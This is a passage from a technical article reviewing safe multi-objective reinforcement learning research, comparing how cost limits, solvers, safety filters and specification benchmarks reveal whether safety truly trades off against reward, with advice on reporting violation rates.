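The same pattern appears in a harder version of the task, which adds vases that the car should neither touch nor knock about. Moghimi and Ávila Pires give each kind of cost its own limit. In one setting, the car earned a return of 16.36 at a total cost of 27.85. With a stricter limit of 15 on each kind of cost, it earned 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, so the return fell by about 0.14 for each unit of cost avoided. In a third setting, it earned 5.24 at a total cost of 2.82. Compared with the second setting, the return fell by about 0.93 for each unit avoided, more than six times as much.

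Limits can also interact. When all limits started at zero, raising only the hazard limit to 25 increased the return by 2.7, and raising only the limit for moving vases increased it by 6.9. Raising both increased it by 13.6, more than the two separate increases combined. A car with some freedom to pass near hazards still can't use much of it if vases block the way.

### Tasks where safety costs little

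Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that changing the cost limit hardly changed the return in most of the benchmark's speed-limit tasks. With the simulated ant and two-legged walker, their method outperformed its rivals while incurring almost no cost. The objectives in these tasks barely conflict, at least over the range of limits tested.

A fixed limit can be easy to meet in one task and very hard to meet in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested this by applying a limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A standard constrained method earned a reward of 23.50 in the goal task, but only 1.81 in the box-pushing task and 2.62 in the button-pressing task. Rewards in different tasks aren't directly comparable, but the paper describes the last two as a collapse to near zero.

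Comparing constrained with unconstrained training is another way to measure how much reward is lost to safety. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on eight simulated tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten training runs for each method. PPO, which ignored safety costs, still stayed under the cost limit of 25 in two of the eight tasks at the easiest level. In one of those two, it also earned the highest reward of any method that respected the limit, so the limit did not reduce the achievable reward there. At the hardest level, PPO exceeded the limit in every task.

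In one illustrative episode of the goal task for each method, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO, a constrained method, went around most hazards and reached 31. CRPO reached only 6% fewer goals, but a single pair of episodes doesn't establish a typical difference.

No method was both the safest and the best rewarded across all 24 combinations of task and level. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training, kept cost within the limit in 23 of the 24 but had the highest reward among safe methods in only two. P3O had the highest reward in eight but kept cost within the limit in 17. These results alone do not establish that safety requires giving up much reward in most tasks, as a change to one training setting shows.

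### A conflict in the task or a weakness in training

One setting controls how far each update may change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 in the box-pushing task, the rewards of three constrained methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. For two of the three methods, cost stayed close to the limit across most of the settings tested. Poor tuning caused much of the reward loss that had seemed to come from enforcing safety.

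A measured front includes only the policies the learner found. Suppose the wheeled robot has tried the shortcut, scored [3, −2, 3], and staying parked, scored [−3, 3, −3], but has not discovered the detour, scored [1, 1, 1]. Avoiding the hazard then seems to require giving up 6 points on the goal and 6 on time. Once the robot finds the detour, the loss falls to 2 points on each, although the task is the same.

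The car in the vase task is a real example. With all limits at zero, its return was −0.33 and its total cost was 4.30. The setting that earned a return of 5.24 had a lower mean cost, 2.82, and was lower on each kind of cost. Training under the strictest limits therefore missed a policy with a higher return and lower costs, so its result can't be on the task's true Pareto front.

Comparing results under a strict and a looser safety limit is a useful general check on training. Any policy that meets the strict limit also meets the looser one, so relaxing the limit can't lower the best achievable return. If the measured return falls, or if the policy trained under the looser limit is safer, the cause is either faulty training or too few test runs.

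*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a more ambiguous failure. On a simulated racing task, a constrained method with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35 exceeded its limit by more when the limit was tighter. Perhaps no policy can drive the course at a cost of 15, or perhaps one can and the method didn't learn it. One training run per limit isn't enough to tell which.

#### When a solver can find a safe plan

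A better way to tell them apart is to find a safe and successful solution by other means. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) does this for industrial planning problems, such as scheduling chemical production, running power stations and managing stock. Most of the problems have no randomness, so an optimisation solver that knows all the rules can calculate the highest possible reward without breaking any constraint.

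They trained eight safe-learning algorithms and counted a problem as reasonably solved if an algorithm got within 35% of the solver's reward with a violation cost below 25. At least one algorithm managed this in inventory management, power generation, grid storage and two versions of maintenance scheduling. None did in blending materials or in either of two production-scheduling problems. The solver satisfied every constraint in these problems too, so the conflict between reward and safety can't explain why the algorithms did much worse than the task allows.

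Unlike the agent, the solver knows the model and future demand. But without randomness, an agent could in principle follow the solver's plan step by step, so a good safe policy exists. Running the solver again without the safety constraints would show how much reward the task itself requires an agent to give up for safety.

Ramanujam and colleagues also compared the algorithms with one another on reward and violations, and called an algorithm Pareto-efficient if no other did better on both. TRPO-Lagrangian was Pareto-efficient in seven problems but met the cost limit in only five, so at least two of its Pareto-efficient results were unsafe. SAC-PID was Pareto-efficient in three problems and met the limit in one.

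To choose among the Pareto-efficient algorithms, they rescaled reward and violations from 0 to 1 and tried 101 weightings. They acknowledge that this rescaling can shrink large differences in violations. For example, if the worst algorithm has a violation cost of 10,000, costs of 0 and 30 become 0 and 0.003, although only the first meets the limit of 25.

#### Robots among obstacles

A navigation test in *Geometric Pareto Control* (Wu and Scaglione, 2026) shows an even sharper contrast between learners and planners. Five robots had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another. The proposed method assumes a known model of how the robots move. It solves many example problems under different weights, then trains a neural network to produce similar plans quickly. The table gives results over 100 test episodes, where "safe success" means that every robot arrived without a collision.

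| Method | Fixed obstacles: collision-free | Fixed obstacles: safe success | Moving obstacles: collision-free | Moving obstacles: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Solver with limited computing time | – | 60% | 42% | 35% |
| PPO | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CPO (constrained) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with a safety shield | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

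The 99% excludes one scene that Wu and Scaglione classed as unreachable. The result shows that safety and arrival were compatible in almost every scene. The reinforcement learners failed at both, so a trade-off between the two can't explain their results. However, the proposed method was given a model of what they had to learn from experience. The comparison therefore shows what is possible with that knowledge, but it doesn't show how well a better-trained reinforcement learner could do.

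#### What would settle the question

A single policy that is both safe and successful is enough to show that a failure was avoidable. Showing that safety and success really conflict is harder. More training, more exploration and careful tuning all help. If the Pareto front stops improving under several different methods, that is some evidence of a conflict, although all the methods might miss the same policies.

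The strongest evidence that safety and goal-reaching conflict is an exact calculation on a small version of the task, or a proof that every route to the goal crosses a hazard. For maps with random hazards, a path planner can count how many have no clear route. That count would also show how much of AL-STL's 28% navigation cost was avoidable. Another simple test is to retrain the robot without hazards. If it still can't reach the goal, the hazards didn't cause the failure.

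### A safety filter on a truck

A filter that blocks dangerous actions can also shift the Pareto front. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a simulated truck to drive 3 km along a three-lane motorway. The truck could change lanes, adjust its speed or adjust its following distance. The three objectives, all measured in euros, were safe arrival, energy use and the driver's time. Arrival earned €4.41 and a collision cost €1,000.

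The filter allows a lane change only when the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind are large enough. Pathare and colleagues trained the truck with and without it for 500,000 steps in medium traffic. Without the filter, fewer collision-free policies were on the front, and those that usually reached their destination had higher driving costs. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. The filter seems to have improved both safety and efficiency, which suggests that the unfiltered truck's collisions came partly from poor learning.

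For the main results, they trained the filtered truck for a million steps, tried 500 sets of weights, and ran each resulting policy five times. They kept only policies with no collisions, because a truck that crashes early costs little in energy and driver time and would otherwise look efficient.

As with AL-STL's buffer, five runs are too few to establish safety. Some policies may also be on the front by chance, because it was selected from 500 sets of weights.

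The front plots energy cost against driver cost, so it includes policies that use less energy because they don't reach the destination. In medium traffic, one truck drove at 1.4 metres per second, covered 371 metres before time ran out, and had the lowest energy cost of all, €0.12. Only 11 of the 22 policies on this front reached the destination in all five runs.

Among those 11, the fastest truck's driver cost was 14% lower than the slowest's, but its energy cost was 21% higher. The sum of the two costs was always between €3.90 and €4.02, so the choice matters little to an operator who pays both. The front therefore shows in detail how time trades off against energy, but it gives almost no information about how much safety reduces success. Measuring that would require keeping the policies that crash, which a safe Pareto front leaves out, and plotting collision and arrival rates.

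### Whether a policy follows its preference

A single policy that takes the weights as an input can produce a good Pareto front without responding properly to the weights. Raising the weight on safety may leave its behaviour unchanged or even make it less safe.

De las Heras Molins and colleagues call the ability to steer a policy in this way *controllability*. To measure it, they give the policy many sets of weights and rank the sets by their weight on one objective. They compare this ranking with the ranking of the policy's returns on that objective, using Spearman's rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always brings a higher return, 0 means no consistent relationship, and −1 means a higher weight always brings a lower return.

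Agents were trained on three computer games with three objectives each and tested with 30 sets of objective weights. The comparison included ordinary PPO, which doesn't take these weights as input and so can't adjust to them.

| Game | Hypervolume, ignoring weights | Hypervolume, using weights | Correlation for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle game | 1.33 | 0.37 | Death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |
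| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | Food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | Combinations 0.87, dropping 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the agent that ignored the weights had the larger hypervolume because it played better overall, and hypervolume doesn't record which weights produced which outcome. The Tetris agent responded to all its weights, whereas the Snake agent responded strongly to the weight on death but tended to collect less from corpses as the weight on collecting from them rose. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design.

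The correlation also has limits as a test of safety. If a robot's hazard score rises steadily from −2 to −0.2 as the weight on the hazard increases, the correlation is 1, but every run violates the specification. A low correlation can be harmless if the objectives don't conflict and one policy is best for all weights. With three objectives, even a perfect agent may not reach a correlation of 1, because its return on one objective can depend on how the remaining weight is split between the others.

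The truck experiment measured the same problem in another way. *Expected utility* assumes that the designer picks the best available policy for each set of weights, while *mean utility* uses the policy that the agent produces for those weights. After 500,000 steps, Pathare and colleagues' method scored 0.34 on expected utility and −0.30 on mean utility. An older method scored −0.16 and −22.70. With a collision penalty of €1,000, even occasional crashes could account for the older method's larger gap. That method had learned some reasonable policies, but it often wouldn't have produced one for a designer who asked for a particular trade-off.

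Cost limits can fail in the same way, so they need the same test. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires' vase task, raising only the hazard limit from 0 to 25 increased the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89. Raising only the limit for moving vases increased the vase cost from 1.67 to 5.16. The car responded in the right direction both times but used only a fraction of the extra allowance.

### Specifications not seen in training

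An agent may also have to follow a new specification rather than a new weighting. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that treats each condition as either true or false. A typical specification requires the agent to visit coloured zones in a certain order while staying out of others. The benchmark gave agents some specifications of the kind used in training and others that were longer or had a different structure.

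The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the specification, then the share that violated a safety requirement. The results are for a simulated robot that moves among coloured zones, with five training runs per method and 100 test runs each.

| Method | Familiar specifications | New specifications |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58%, 21% | 4%, 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85%, 9% | 63%, 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92%, 6% | 69%, 15% |
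| DeepLTL | 84%, 9% | 71%, 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98%, 1% | 96%, 1% |

For the first four methods, success fell and violations rose because the agents could not handle the new specifications. This differs from moving along a Pareto front, where lower success would come with fewer violations.

GenZ-LTL, which the same group developed, did best on both measures. It treats safety as a hard constraint and handles one subgoal at a time, so a longer specification reduces to a series of familiar short ones. Guo and colleagues attribute its low violation rate to the explicit treatment of safety. That is plausible, but GenZ-LTL differs from the other methods in both respects, and the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

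The differences were larger for tasks with no end, which give an agent many more chances to make a mistake. When the task was to visit two zones repeatedly while avoiding two others, violation rates in the zone world were 46% for GCRL-LTL, 34% for DeepLTL and 4% for GenZ-LTL.

Even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often as specifications grew longer and listed more places to avoid. When several robots had to cooperate, it satisfied the specification in 69% of runs, violated it in 1%, and ran out of time in the other 30%. Reporting both the success rate and the violation rate distinguishes these timeouts from successes and violations.

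### What an evaluator should report

A total is useful for checking whether training achieved its objective, but it should appear beside the scores it combines. Suppose one robot always takes the detour, and another takes it in 95% of runs and the shortcut in 5%.

| Measure | Always the detour | Shortcut in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total robustness | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Mean score vector | [1, 1, 1] | [1.10, 0.85, 1.10] |
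| Mean hazard score in the worst 5% of runs | 1 | −2 |
| Runs that violate the hazard specification | 0% | 5% |

The second robot has the higher total, and its mean hazard score is well above zero. Only the last two rows show that it drives into the hazard. The evaluator should report both rows for every specification, because a violation rate alone doesn't distinguish a robot that clips the edge of the hazard from one that drives through the middle. Averaging a fixed share of the worst runs is also fairer than reporting only the worst run, which tends to get worse as the number of test runs grows.

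A report of no violations should state the number of runs. If 100 independent runs have no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true violation rate is about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a violation, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Extra test runs can't make up for too few training runs, because the same method may learn a safe policy in one training run and an unsafe one in the next. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for the final score extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two training runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. More runs narrowed the interval only slightly, and the hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 training runs. Evaluators should therefore report each trained policy's violation rate as well as the average, since a designer will deploy only one policy.
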